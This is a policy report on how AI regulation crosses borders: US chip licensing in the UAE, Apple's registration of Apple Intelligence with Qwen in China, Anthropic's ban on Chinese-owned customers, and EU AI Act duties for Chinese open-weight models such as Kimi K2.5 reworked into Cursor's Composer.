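Almost none of the published terms concern how a model behaves. The American rules for the UAE cover who receives chips and whether the chips could reach an adversary. The stated aim of the November rule is to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models, which would restrict Chinese developers regardless of how careful they are. G42's tracking system shows who is using a chip, but American officials are looking for banned users, not dangerous model outputs.

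The AI Diffusion Rule came somewhat closer. It made chips and models available to buyers who accepted "safety and security mitigations", in the words of the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. These were mainly meant to keep chips and weights from being stolen or diverted. A developer could have met all of them without testing whether its model helped people make weapons.

The only disclosed term that clearly covers model safety is "responsible AI", in Microsoft's agreement with G42. The agreement's text is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the term requires testing or would stop G42 from releasing a dangerous model. Only Microsoft can enforce it, and Microsoft wants G42 as a customer.

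Security terms reduce some of the risks that safety laws address. Article 55 of the EU AI Act also requires a provider to protect its model against cyberattack. Checks on customers can keep a hostile group from renting enough chips to train its own model. But these terms do not stop an approved developer from training a dangerous model on secure chips in Abu Dhabi.

The US could use chip licences to impose safety rules. BIS already decides who may use chips abroad and for what, and it could add a condition that anybody training a model above 10^26 operations must test it first. Host countries might object to American safety rules attached to chip licences, although the UAE has accepted a good deal of American security policy this way. For now, G42 would have no federal safety duties even if it became an American company, because Congress has not passed any.

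## Apple in China: a distribution deal that changes the model

iPhones sold in San Francisco and Shanghai have nearly the same hardware, but Apple connects them to different AI models. In San Francisco, Apple's assistant, Siri, can offer to pass a question to OpenAI's ChatGPT when ChatGPT could answer it better. In Shanghai, it offers Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese internet company Alibaba. China requires generative AI services to be on a government register before the public can use them, and ChatGPT is not on it.

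### Apple's partners

Apple calls its AI features Apple Intelligence. In most countries they combine Apple's own models, some of which run on the phone, with optional access to ChatGPT. Apple built one of its cloud models with technology licensed from Google's Gemini, according to Counterpoint Research's *Apple AI in China competition heats up*.

Apple announced the mainland Chinese version of Apple Intelligence on 31 October 2026. The technology site 爱范儿 described how it works in *刚刚，国行 Apple 智能官宣，但满血 SiriAI 还得等* (2026).

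| Function | Most countries | Mainland China |
|---|---|---|
| Features that run on the phone | Apple's own models | Apple's own models, customised for China |
| Harder questions and longer texts | ChatGPT | Qwen |
| Image search through the camera | Google and others | Baidu, a Chinese search company |
| Siri AI, the new assistant Apple presented in June 2026 | Included | Missing |

Siri asks the user before it sends anything to Qwen. Apple has not committed to one version of Qwen, so the model can change whenever Alibaba improves it.

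Alibaba may have done more than supply Qwen. In August, Reuters reported, citing three unnamed people, that Apple had trained a large language model specifically for China with Alibaba's support. AsiaOne carried the story as *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba's support* (2026). In its announcement, as relayed by 3DM's *国行Apple智能官宣落地 接入阿里千问11月4日开启测试* (2026), Apple credits itself with the underlying models and mentions Alibaba only in connection with Qwen.

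Which version an iPhone runs depends largely on where it was bought. According to 爱范儿, every iPhone sold in mainland China gets the Chinese version. Other iPhones get it while their users are in the mainland, if their Apple account has a billing address there or they have not signed in to an account. Users of the Chinese version keep it when they travel, so an iPhone bought in Shanghai still offers Qwen in Berlin. Chinese law probably doesn't require Apple to keep the Chinese version running abroad, because the main rules cover services to the public inside mainland China.

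### Two years of waiting for approval

Apple Intelligence came out in the United States in October 2024. iClarified's *Apple AI Launch in China Delayed Amid Approval Roadblocks and Trade Tensions* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that Apple and Alibaba applied for approval in China in 2025, but the applications stalled amid trade tensions with the United States. If that report is right, the delay was partly political, and even a perfect application might not have ended it.

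In March 2026, Apple Intelligence briefly appeared on Chinese iPhones by mistake. Shanghai lawyer You Yunting said this exposed Apple to administrative penalties, according to The Next Web's *Apple Intelligence briefly goes live in China without approval*.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), registered the service on 8 July. 第一财经's *国行苹果AI"靴子落地"，但阿里、苹果的硬仗才刚开始* (2026) reports that the registered company is an Apple subsidiary, Apple Technology Development (Shanghai), and that the entry covers only iPhones. The CAC published the entry a week later, along with those of six other phone services, including Samsung's and Huawei's.

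Apple needed a second approval, from the industry ministry, which licenses every phone model that connects to Chinese networks. In late September the ministry added three registration numbers to the licences of several iPhones, one for Apple Intelligence and two for Alibaba's models. On 15 October Tim Cook, Apple's executive chairman, said in Shanghai that China had approved the service (China Daily, *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai*, 2026). Developers have been testing it since 4 November, and Apple plans to release it to all users of supported iPhones in December. iPads and Macs still need approval.

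### How a service gets onto the register

The basic rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in 2023. They took effect that August and cover anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, sound or video to the public in mainland China, including through an API. They exempt companies and researchers who develop or use a model without offering it to the Chinese public. If Brazos had trained Tern in Shanghai, the Measures would not have covered its engineers' use of the model between April and September.

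The duty to register applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice that includes any public chatbot. The process works roughly like this:

1. The company checks its training data and the model's answers against a government standard and writes a security assessment.
2. It sends the assessment to the CAC's provincial office with its user terms, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
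3. Provincial officials question the model themselves and, if satisfied, pass the file to the CAC in Beijing.
4. The CAC adds the service to its published register, and the company displays the registration number to users.
5. After launch, the company must stop any unlawful output it discovers, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities.

The requirement is officially a filing rather than a licence, but the CAC can still block a launch by not accepting the filing. In China, unlike in the EU, a company breaks the rules if it launches a service before it is on the register.

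Companies that only build on a registered model can make a simpler filing at the provincial office. A technical document that regulators have used since February 2024 also told companies that build on somebody else's model to choose a registered one. According to Apple World Today, a senior CAC official said that foreign phone makers would find approval "simple and straightforward" if they used Chinese models that were already approved, but long and difficult otherwise. Apple's choice of Qwen followed that advice, but its own on-device model had to be registered.

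The phone maker that builds Tern into its assistant would face the same choice in Shanghai. It could ask Brazos to help put an American model through Chinese tests, or it could replace Tern with Qwen in the phones it sells there. Most companies would probably replace Tern.

### What the test asks

The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups, and a company must write at least 2,000 test questions that cover all of them. The company then draws at least 1,000 of these questions at random, and the model must answer at least 90 percent of those acceptably.

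In a separate refusal test, the model must refuse at least 285 of 300 questions that it should refuse, and may refuse no more than 15 of 300 that it should answer. The second group includes questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a model can't pass by refusing everything sensitive, and the company has to teach it acceptable answers.

Eight of the 31 risks are violations of "core socialist values". Several of these are political, such as inciting the overthrow of the socialist system, harming the national image and encouraging separatism. Others, such as promoting terrorism or pornography, would be familiar in other countries. The other 23 risks cover discrimination, business misconduct, violations of people's rights, and inaccuracy in sensitive uses such as medicine.

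Each of the eight risks needs at least 50 test questions, as does each kind of discrimination. The other fourteen risks need at least 20 each. Companies should also block at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination.

None of the 31 is about a model's dangerous capabilities. The document's introduction tells companies to watch for models that deceive people or copy themselves, and for use in making malware or biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no questions or pass mark for these risks. The part of the Chinese test that a company can fail barely covers the four risks that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must examine. A registered model may still be safe in those respects, since its developer can test for them voluntarily, but registration is not evidence of that.

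### Changes in 2025 and 2026

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced the technical document in November 2025 and kept the 31 risks. In September 2025, Chinese standards bodies published a second version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which gives much more attention to weapons and loss of control than the first did. The framework is voluntary, so it has not closed the gap in the test.

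China's labelling rules for AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025. A company must put a visible or audible label on content that people could mistake for human work, and it must add a hidden label to the file's metadata that identifies the service. Social media platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn users about AI-generated content. App stores must ask developers whether their apps generate content with AI and check their labelling material, so Apple has duties both as the operator of its Chinese App Store and for its own AI features.

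China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, raises fines and adds a general provision on AI that calls for risk monitoring and security assessment. It also extends the liability of foreigners, which used to apply mainly to attacks on critical infrastructure and now covers any activity abroad that endangers China's cybersecurity.

The register now also includes models that run on the phone itself. The July notice listing Apple cites the Interim Measures as its basis, according to the text in 新浪's *苹果AI在中国完成备案，合作方包括阿里* (2026), so a company can't avoid registration by keeping user data off its servers.

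### Foreign services that do not register

Under Article 20 of the Interim Measures, if a service from abroad breaks the rules, the CAC tells other bodies to take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking it. China can do that without finding the company's assets or winning a case abroad, so it can enforce its rules against a developer with no office in the country. But blocking only keeps a model out, and the CAC cannot use it to make a developer in California test the model better.

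Most American labs have never tested this, because they stay out of China. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT there and has blocked Chinese API traffic since July 2024. Anthropic's terms also exclude China. Neither company has to register, label its output for Chinese users or answer the CAC's questions. Chinese users who reach the services through foreign connections break the companies' terms, and their use does not make the companies registered providers.

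### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic went further in September 2025, barring any organisation whose ownership puts it under control from a region Anthropic doesn't serve, wherever the organisation operates. Chinese companies had still been getting access to Claude through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that such companies can face legal demands to share data or work with intelligence services. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reported that the rule covers organisations more than 50 percent owned, "directly or indirectly", by companies headquartered in those regions. The rule also applies to customers who use Claude through cloud services.

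Anthropic has not published a method for counting shares owned "indirectly." Suppose a Shanghai group owns 60 percent of a Singapore holding company, which owns 70 percent of a Berlin software firm. Multiplying the shares gives the group 42 percent of the Berlin firm, which is under the limit. The other method, which goes step by step, counts all of the holding company's 70 percent because the group owns a majority of the holding company. That puts the Berlin firm over the limit. The US Treasury uses the step-by-step method for its sanctions.

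The methods can also disagree in the opposite direction, for example if the group owns only 45 percent of the holding company but has bought 25 percent of the Berlin firm directly.

| Shanghai group's shares | Multiplying | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the holding company | 42%, allowed | 70%, barred |
| 45% of the holding company and 25% of the Berlin firm | 56.5%, barred | 25%, allowed |

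Anthropic's wording about control favours the step-by-step method in the first case, because the Shanghai group can choose the directors at both levels. The wording may also bar the Berlin firm in the second case, because Anthropic gives 50 percent ownership only as an example of control. The percentage test counts shares held by companies from unsupported regions, so it does not clearly cover Chinese founders who personally own a start-up in Singapore, as at Manus before its sale.

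No statute required Anthropic to adopt this rule, so if the Berlin firm hides its owners, it only breaks a contract. Anthropic can change the rule or make exceptions without asking anyone, and a customer who thinks Anthropic has miscounted can't appeal to a regulator. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first American AI company to take such a step, and that an executive put the cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

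Enforcing the rule is hard, because public records in Berlin may show the Singapore company but not the owners behind it. In July 2026, ten months after the rule came in, 第一财经 reported Alibaba's decision to ban Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, throughout the company. The ban suggests that some Alibaba staff had been using the tool.

### Who is responsible for which model

On a Chinese iPhone, Alibaba has the registration and content duties for Qwen, and Apple's Shanghai subsidiary has them for Apple's own service. OpenAI has none because its model is not in the product. If Qwen gives a user in Shanghai an unlawful answer, the CAC can take action against Alibaba and perhaps Apple.

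Chinese rules have therefore changed what Apple sells without changing ChatGPT. Because Apple replaced the model, the rules affect almost only phones in China. By contrast, after the US order of June 2026, Anthropic added a filter to Fable 5 for users everywhere.

This also splits the safety work between companies. Suppose a researcher in Boston gets ChatGPT to explain, through Siri, how to make a pathogen more dangerous. OpenAI's fix would protect iPhones in Boston and Berlin but not in Shanghai. Alibaba would have to check for itself whether Qwen has the same weakness, and the registration test would not prompt it to do so.

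Apple's on-device model is a partial exception, because a foreign company's model entered the Chinese system. *Apple Turns to Alibaba to Help Build AI Model for China* (2026) noted Reuters' view that Apple could become the first foreign company to run its own model in China. Samsung's service got onto the register on the same day, so whether Apple was first depends on whose models Samsung uses. Either way, the Chinese system admits foreign companies, at least those willing to make a separate version for China and register it through a local subsidiary.

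That took Apple more than two years. It had a strong reason to persist because it sells millions of phones in China, where Chinese rivals already offered AI features. A lab that sells only access to its models has no such business there to protect, and Anthropic, for one, treats the Chinese government's influence over companies as a reason to stay out of China.

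## Chinese open-weight models run and modified abroad

China's registration rules apply to services for the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer can therefore publish a model's weights for the rest of the world without the approval that Apple needed for Chinese iPhones. Companies abroad can host the model, retrain it and sell it under another name. In early 2026, Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, became part of a popular American coding tool in this way.

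### From Beijing to Stuttgart

The Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K2.5's weights in January. Fireworks AI, a California company that runs open-weight models for paying customers, put them on its servers. Anysphere, the San Francisco company that makes the coding tool Cursor, trained the model further and released the result in March as Composer 2. A programmer in Stuttgart who uses Composer 2 in Cursor is using a Chinese model that an American company has modified.

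Anysphere left Kimi out of its launch announcement and confirmed the connection only after users spotted references to it, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Moonshot's staff seem to have been surprised. BestHub's *Is Cursor’s Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?* recounts that they tested how Composer 2 splits text into pieces, found that it matched Kimi, and publicly asked Anysphere about the licence and payment. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot's official account then congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks under "an authorized commercial partnership".

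| Who | Duties under the EU AI Act | Licence and contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Provider of Kimi K2.5; owes a copyright policy and a summary of the training data | Lets anyone use the weights; has a commercial deal covering Fireworks and Cursor |
| Fireworks AI | None for hosting the model | Owes Anysphere the computing it pays for |
| Anysphere | Provider of the Cursor tool and, very probably, of Composer 2 | Owes Kimi a visible credit, unless its deal says otherwise |
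| Customer in Stuttgart | None for the model | Accepts Anysphere's terms |

Kimi's licence requires products to credit the model only if they have more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. BestHub applies the clause to Cursor because of its $29.3 billion valuation, which is not one of the licence's criteria. Cursor was over the revenue limit anyway, since it had already announced annualised revenue of $1 billion, or about $83 million a month, in late 2025.

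### The one-third rule

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the new version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a change as significant if the modification used more than a third as much computation as training the original model.

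For a model without systemic risk, the count covers the computation that directly updates the model's parameters. The Commission uses a wider count for models with systemic risk, and for deciding whether a model belongs in that class. This count also includes the computation spent on generating private training data, including discarded examples, and on training any existing weights the developer started from. It excludes safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of a larger model whose answers the developer used as training data.

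For Kimi K2.5, the Commission's formula gives a rough figure: six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (the pieces of text a model learns from). Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) puts the model at a trillion parameters, of which it uses 32 billion for each token, and 15.5 trillion tokens. Only the active parameters do any work, so the estimate is 6 × 3.2 × 10^10 × 1.55 × 10^13, or about 3 × 10^24 operations. A third of that is 10^24. (The token figure may describe only an earlier version's training, in which case the true total is higher.)

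If an insurer in Cologne trained Kimi K2.5 three times over on two billion tokens of its claims letters, the same formula would give 1.2 × 10^21 operations, far below the threshold. But Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Anysphere, said that only about a quarter of the computation behind its Composer 2 came from the base model, so Anysphere added about three times as much as Moonshot had used. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) puts Anysphere's share at 85 percent for Composer 2.5, which came out in May on the same base.

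| Modification of Kimi K2.5 | Operations added | Share of the original training | New provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer's fine-tune | 1.2 × 10^21 | 0.04% | No |
| Composer 2 | about 9 × 10^24 | 300% | Yes |
| Composer 2.5 | about 1.7 × 10^25 | 570% | Yes |

Robinson was presumably defending Cursor's originality, but by his figure Anysphere is also the provider of Composer 2. This conclusion doesn't depend on the estimate for Kimi, because Robinson gave a proportion. Even if only a fifth of Anysphere's computation counted under the Commission's rules, that fifth would equal 60 percent of the computation used to train the original model. When the Commission wrote the guidelines in July 2025, it expected few modifications to cross the threshold.

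A modifier has lighter duties than the original provider. Its documentation, copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the modification. But if the original model has systemic risk, so does the modified one, and the modifier must notify the Commission and assess the risks.

Kimi K2.5 is probably below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations, but Composer may not be. The wider count, which includes the compute used to train the weights Anysphere started from, is about 1.2 × 10^25 for Composer 2 and about 2 × 10^25 for Composer 2.5. The estimate is too rough to show whether Composer 2 exceeds the threshold, but Composer 2.5 would exceed it even if the estimate were 40 percent too high. If Composer 2.5 does exceed it, Anysphere owes the AI Office a notification and a risk assessment for a coding model, although Kimi K2.5 alone would not have put either Anysphere or Moonshot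 over the threshold.

A company that neither knows nor can estimate how much computation trained the original model has to use a lower limit. For a model without systemic risk, this is a third of 10^23 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^22, which is a thirtieth of the limit worked out for Kimi. The insurer's changes would stay below either limit. In *General-purpose AI models*, the law firm CMS advises companies like the insurer to record why their changes stay below the limit.

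The rule of thumb relies on computation, which is a poor measure of some changes. Someone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing, according to a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Removing safeguards can greatly change a model's systemic risk, so the general principle would make that person a provider, but the rule of thumb would not. The Commission justifies its threshold by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee the effects of larger modifications. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones, so the developer of an open-weight model with systemic risk would have to assume that people will remove its safeguards.

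### What an open-source licence excuses

Moonshot's list of duties in the table is short because of an exemption for free and open-source models. Providers of these models do not have to write technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on their models, or appoint a representative in the EU. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data, because publishing a model's weights reveals little about that data.

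To qualify, a developer must publish the weights together with information on the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anybody use, change and pass on the model free of charge. It may require credit to the author, and it may ban dangerous uses if the ban is proportionate and doesn't discriminate. Some common terms disqualify a model:

- a limit to research or non-commercial use;
- a ban on passing the model on;
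- a need for an extra licence above a certain number of users;
- free use for academics with a charge for companies.

Kimi K2.5 probably qualifies for the exemption, since its licence requires only attribution from large companies. The House Homeland Security Committee noted that the licences for some newer Chinese models require certain large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, so those models may not qualify. Developers can sell API access alongside free weights and still qualify, as long as buying it is optional.

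The exemption ends if the model has systemic risk. The Commission justifies the exemption by arguing that open publication already gives outsiders much of the information that the documents would contain. That argument doesn't apply to risk, because publishing the weights of a model that helps people attack computer systems doesn't make the model safer.

The Chinese legal commentary *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (Huxiu, 2026) tells developers that every frontier model with 70 billion parameters or more has the full systemic-risk duties. The Act instead sets its threshold by computation, at 10^25 operations. Kimi K2.5 has a trillion parameters and still seems to fall below it. A model distilled from another model's answers could come close to the frontier while its own computation stays far below the threshold. The House committees accuse major Chinese developers of copying American models this way through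 fake accounts. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk based on its abilities, which would end the exemption.

### Licences that exclude whole regions

Some developers try to avoid European law. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, publishes several of its Hunyuan models under a community licence that doesn't apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea. The licence forbids people to use the models or their output there. Unlike Meta's Llama 4 licence, it makes no exception for products that others have built with the model.

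Tencent's licence bars all European use, so Tencent has a much stronger claim than Meta to have excluded the EU clearly enough to pass the AI Act's duties to a downstream company. But Tencent also uploads its weights to public sites that Europeans can reach, which would normally place a model on the EU market. Whether the licence terms outweigh the public download is untested. The AI Act can't be Tencent's only reason for the ban, because the ban also covers Britain, which has no AI statute. Copyright or data protection law may be another reason.

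The weights spread despite the exclusion. Suppose a software company in Hamburg downloads a compressed copy of a Hunyuan model, which a hobbyist has uploaded under a new name, and builds it into a tool for German law firms. The company has no licence, so Tencent could sue, though it has little to gain. If the exclusion holds, the company is also the model's provider, perhaps without knowing whose model it has. Unlike the phone maker with only API access to Tern, it has the weights and can test the model itself, but it can't summarise training data it has never seen.

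Such cases could be common. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had more than 100,000 derivative models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, according to longform.social's account of *Two Loops* (2026), a paper by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission.

### Enforcing rules against a developer in Hangzhou

In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what personal data it collected and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, had just released a chatbot that became one of the most downloaded apps in the world. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation.

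By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. The order covered DeepSeek's service and had no effect on its weights. A company in Milan could still download the model and run it on its own machines without sending Italians' data to China. The Garante was enforcing privacy law, so it had no reason to ask whether the model was dangerous.

Italy's competition regulator, which also enforces consumer law, got further. It investigated whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its chatbot can make things up, and closed the case around the start of 2026 after the company promised better warnings. DeepSeek had no Italian office to protect, so it probably cooperated because it wanted Italian users. A developer that only publishes weights and earns nothing in Europe has less reason to cooperate.

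There is no public evidence that the AI Office has acted against a Chinese provider. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen would not name the companies that received the Office's first formal requests in August 2026, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Chinese developers may well be among them, since some requests went to companies that had ignored informal questions about copyright. A company that ignores a formal request gets another one, and then risks a fine.

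Collecting a fine from Moonshot would be very hard if it has no money in Europe, because courts rarely enforce another country's regulatory penalties. The Commission's other powers depend on cooperation too. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September a Commission spokesman raised the possibility of recalling models, but Moonshot couldn't recall downloaded copies of Kimi even if it wanted to. Providers of open models without systemic risk are also exempt from appointing a representative in the EU, who might have answered the AI Office's questions.

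Open weights do give the AI Office one advantage, because it can download Kimi and test it without asking Moonshot for access, which it couldn't do with a closed model from California. It can also act against companies within its reach. Alibaba runs data centres in Frankfurt and, according to Huxiu, has expanded its work with Siemens, which is building Qwen into its industrial software. The Commission could put pressure on Alibaba through that business, and Siemens has its own reasons to want a compliant supplier. For Composer, the AI Office can deal with Anysphere, which has European customers and a good deal to lose.

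The Chinese government can act directly against these developers. The Cyberspace Administration of China is reportedly investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over data that may have reached Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*). The investigation concerns Chinese data leaving the country, so it would not help a user in Stuttgart.

### The American position

The US has no binding federal rule on which Chinese open-weight models an American company may use. The government's unpublished review framework of August 2026 covers only closed models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that officials included a statement that nothing in the framework restricts open models after release. Even if the framework had covered open models, it would have been poorly suited to the Chinese developer Moonshot, because it is voluntary and depends on companies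 wanting the US government's goodwill.

In 2025 the administration considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. It also considered putting Chinese developers on the Entity List. The Commerce Department has listed one of them, Zhipu, but the listing does not stop Americans from downloading Zhipu's weights.

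The House committees want limits on the use of Chinese models. Their chairs, the Republicans Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, began investigating Airbnb and Anysphere in April and published their report on 20 November. They compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid billions to remove. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of their twelve recommendations. Under these proposals, which are not yet law, Congress or the administration would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and companies would have to list the models inside their products.

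Cursor is an example of why such a ban would be hard to write. Senator Cotton's office complained in July that defence contractors use Cursor's Kimi-based tools to build software for the Pentagon. Cursor's Composer 2.5 starts from Chinese weights, but the American training added to them accounts for 85 percent of the computation. Under the EU's rule, Cursor's American maker, Anysphere, is responsible for the model. A rule about origin would have to specify whether any Chinese ancestor is enough to ban a model. The launch announcement didn't mention Kimi, which suggests that buyers often couldn't tell whether a model had such an ancestor. The question may soon not apply to Anysphere, which is training new models from scratch, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

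The chairs mainly worry about dependence on China and hidden weaknesses in the models, but they also point to a risk that safety laws cover. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous for general release. Barring Zhipu from federal contracts would not stop an attacker from downloading the model and using it.

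### Who should carry the duties

Defenders of open models point to June 2026, when an American order cut off customers around the world from Fable 5 in one evening. No government can do that to weights on a company's own server. Huxiu cites a Financial Times report that the order made a deep impression on European companies. It also gives the example of Lindy, a software company that cut the cost of running its models by about 95 percent when it moved from Claude to DeepSeek. Open weights also let universities and regulators test a model without the developer's permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC, in a story reposted on Slashdot, that banning China's open models is ultimately impossible.

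The protection against a shutdown covers only versions that a company already has. According to the House committees, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If it did, the insurer in Cologne could keep running Kimi K2.5 but would not get its successor.

The case for putting duties on hosts is that a government can enforce them. Moonshot is in Beijing, while Fireworks has an office, staff and bank accounts in California. A host can also test a model before offering it, watch for misuse and close accounts, none of which Moonshot can do once somebody else runs its weights. In June the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) recommended that the Commerce Department set best practices for cloud companies to test the security of models from untrusted developers. The order the administration considered in 2025 would have gone much further by making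 hosts liable.

Hosts would answer that they didn't train the model and don't know what went into it, and that customers would move to a less careful host or run the model themselves. The second point is weaker for the largest models. Kimi K2.5 has a trillion parameters, which take up about 500 gigabytes even at four bits each, so it needs a server with several data-centre chips. Most people who want to use it have to go through a host. Smaller models run on an office computer, so a rule for hosts would do little about them.

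A duty to test powerful models before selling access to them, and to report serious misuse, therefore seems reasonable for a company like Fireworks. It would miss customers who rent bare machines and load the weights themselves, as a well-funded attacker probably would. In that case, the cloud company sells only computing power and may not know which model is running.

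## Do labs apply the strictest rules everywhere?

A lab that sells one model in the EU, California and South Korea can meet each government's rules separately or follow the strictest rule on each point everywhere. In late 2026, the leading American labs do some of both. Each writes one safety framework for all markets and mostly sells the same model everywhere, but launch dates, features and contract terms often differ by country. It is harder to show that EU rules led to the shared practices, because several labs were already doing much of what is in the EU's Code of Practice.

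### Bradford's five conditions

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. She argued that it needs a large market, a capable regulator, strict rules, customers who cannot move away, and products that companies cannot easily vary by market. When these conditions hold, companies choose to follow the EU rule worldwide, which scholars call the de facto effect. When other governments copy the rule, it is called the de jure effect.

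The EU has about 450 million consumers, and none of the leading American labs has left it altogether. But a lab weighs its European sales against the cost and risk of operating there. The maximum fine for Brazos, the hypothetical developer of Tern, is larger than its yearly European sales, so Brazos could reasonably leave. A lab that earned a quarter of its revenue in the EU would find it much harder to leave.

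The regulator is the weaker part of the European case, because the AI Office has few staff to use its new powers and has not yet fined anyone.

Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, explain that EU rules must be strict enough for a company that meets them to satisfy other governments too. No frontier law passes that test on every point. The Code of Practice sets a shorter deadline than New York for reporting some kinds of accident and a longer one for others, and California covers models used only inside a company more clearly than the EU does. A lab that wanted one worldwide rule would have to assemble it from several laws. Including China's content rules would change what the model tells users outside China about Chinese politics.

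The condition about customers holds fairly well. An investor can avoid a rule on share trading by trading in another country, but the AI Act applies to a model offered to a user in Munich wherever the lab has its offices or computers. The lab can still refuse to offer its models in the EU, as Meta did with some of its Llama models. Compliance gives it little reason to refuse, because testing and paperwork hardly change what users get.

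### What a lab can split by market

Whether a company can sell different versions of its product in different places depends on which part of the product a rule affects. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) compares the yearly cost of keeping a separate European version with the sales a company would lose elsewhere by applying the European rule there too. The company applies the rule worldwide if the separate version would cost more than the lost sales, and makes two versions if it would cost less.

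Suppose EU copyright rules lead Brazos to leave some newspapers out of Tern's training data. Tern gets slightly worse, and Brazos loses 0.5 percent of its €9.8 billion in sales outside the EU, which is €49 million. A separate pre-training run for Europe would cost, say, €300 million, so Brazos leaves the newspapers out for everyone.

The rule might instead concern a feature, requiring Tern to ask European users before it remembers personal details. Asking all users would again cost Brazos €49 million, while a setting that depends on the user's country would cost perhaps €1 million. Brazos therefore adds the setting, and Americans see no change.

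Siegmann and Anderljung call the expensive kind of split "early forking", in which a company changes something fundamental early in development and then maintains two versions side by side. For a frontier model, that would mean splitting at pre-training. Splitting at a later stage is much cheaper. Apple, for example, adapted its own models for China. A lab could therefore afford to sell Europeans a more cautious version of the same model.

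Labs mostly don't make different versions of a model for different countries, probably because each version would need its own tests and repairs. For example, Anthropic applied its new cybersecurity filter for Fable 5 to everyone.

Safety testing is different because a lab pays for a test once and learns something about every copy of the model. If European rules lead Brazos to hire outside evaluators, and they find that Tern helps people grow dangerous viruses, Brazos also knows this about the Tern it sells in Ohio. But a lab could still sell the model in the US in March, finish the European risk assessment in April and launch in Paris in May.

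In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google promises to assess a new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before its first release outside the company, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. The published policies of OpenAI and xAI also put evaluations before release, without limiting them to one market. Pre-training and what a test reveals are hard to vary by country, but labs could more easily vary fine-tuning, filters and the date of a test, which they keep uniform largely by choice.

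### Late launches and missing features

Launch dates are easy to split, and companies split them often.

| Product | United States | EU | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot, now Gemini | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months |
| Anthropic's Claude app | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months |
| xAI's Grok | December 2023 | May 2024 | 5 months |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months |
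| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | Under 3 months |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | None |
| Meta's Muse agent | 8 September 2026 | 7 December 2026 | 3 months |

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, after the first five products had all reached Europe, so those duties could not have applied to any of the five at launch. Bard, Claude and Grok arrived before the Act entered into force.

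Other laws explain some of these delays. Google postponed Bard's European launch after Ireland's Data Protection Commission complained that Google had given it too little information about privacy. In June 2024, Apple announced that it would hold back Apple Intelligence and iPhone Mirroring, which lets people use their phone from a Mac, in the EU that year. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes the largest platforms open their systems to rivals. Apple argued that opening these features to other companies' devices would endanger users' privacy. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took the announcement as an admission that the features would shut out competitors.

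Apple did the same with a smaller feature in September 2025, when it launched live translation through its AirPods but not in the EU. It said it needed extra engineering work to comply with the Digital Markets Act, and EU users got the feature in December.

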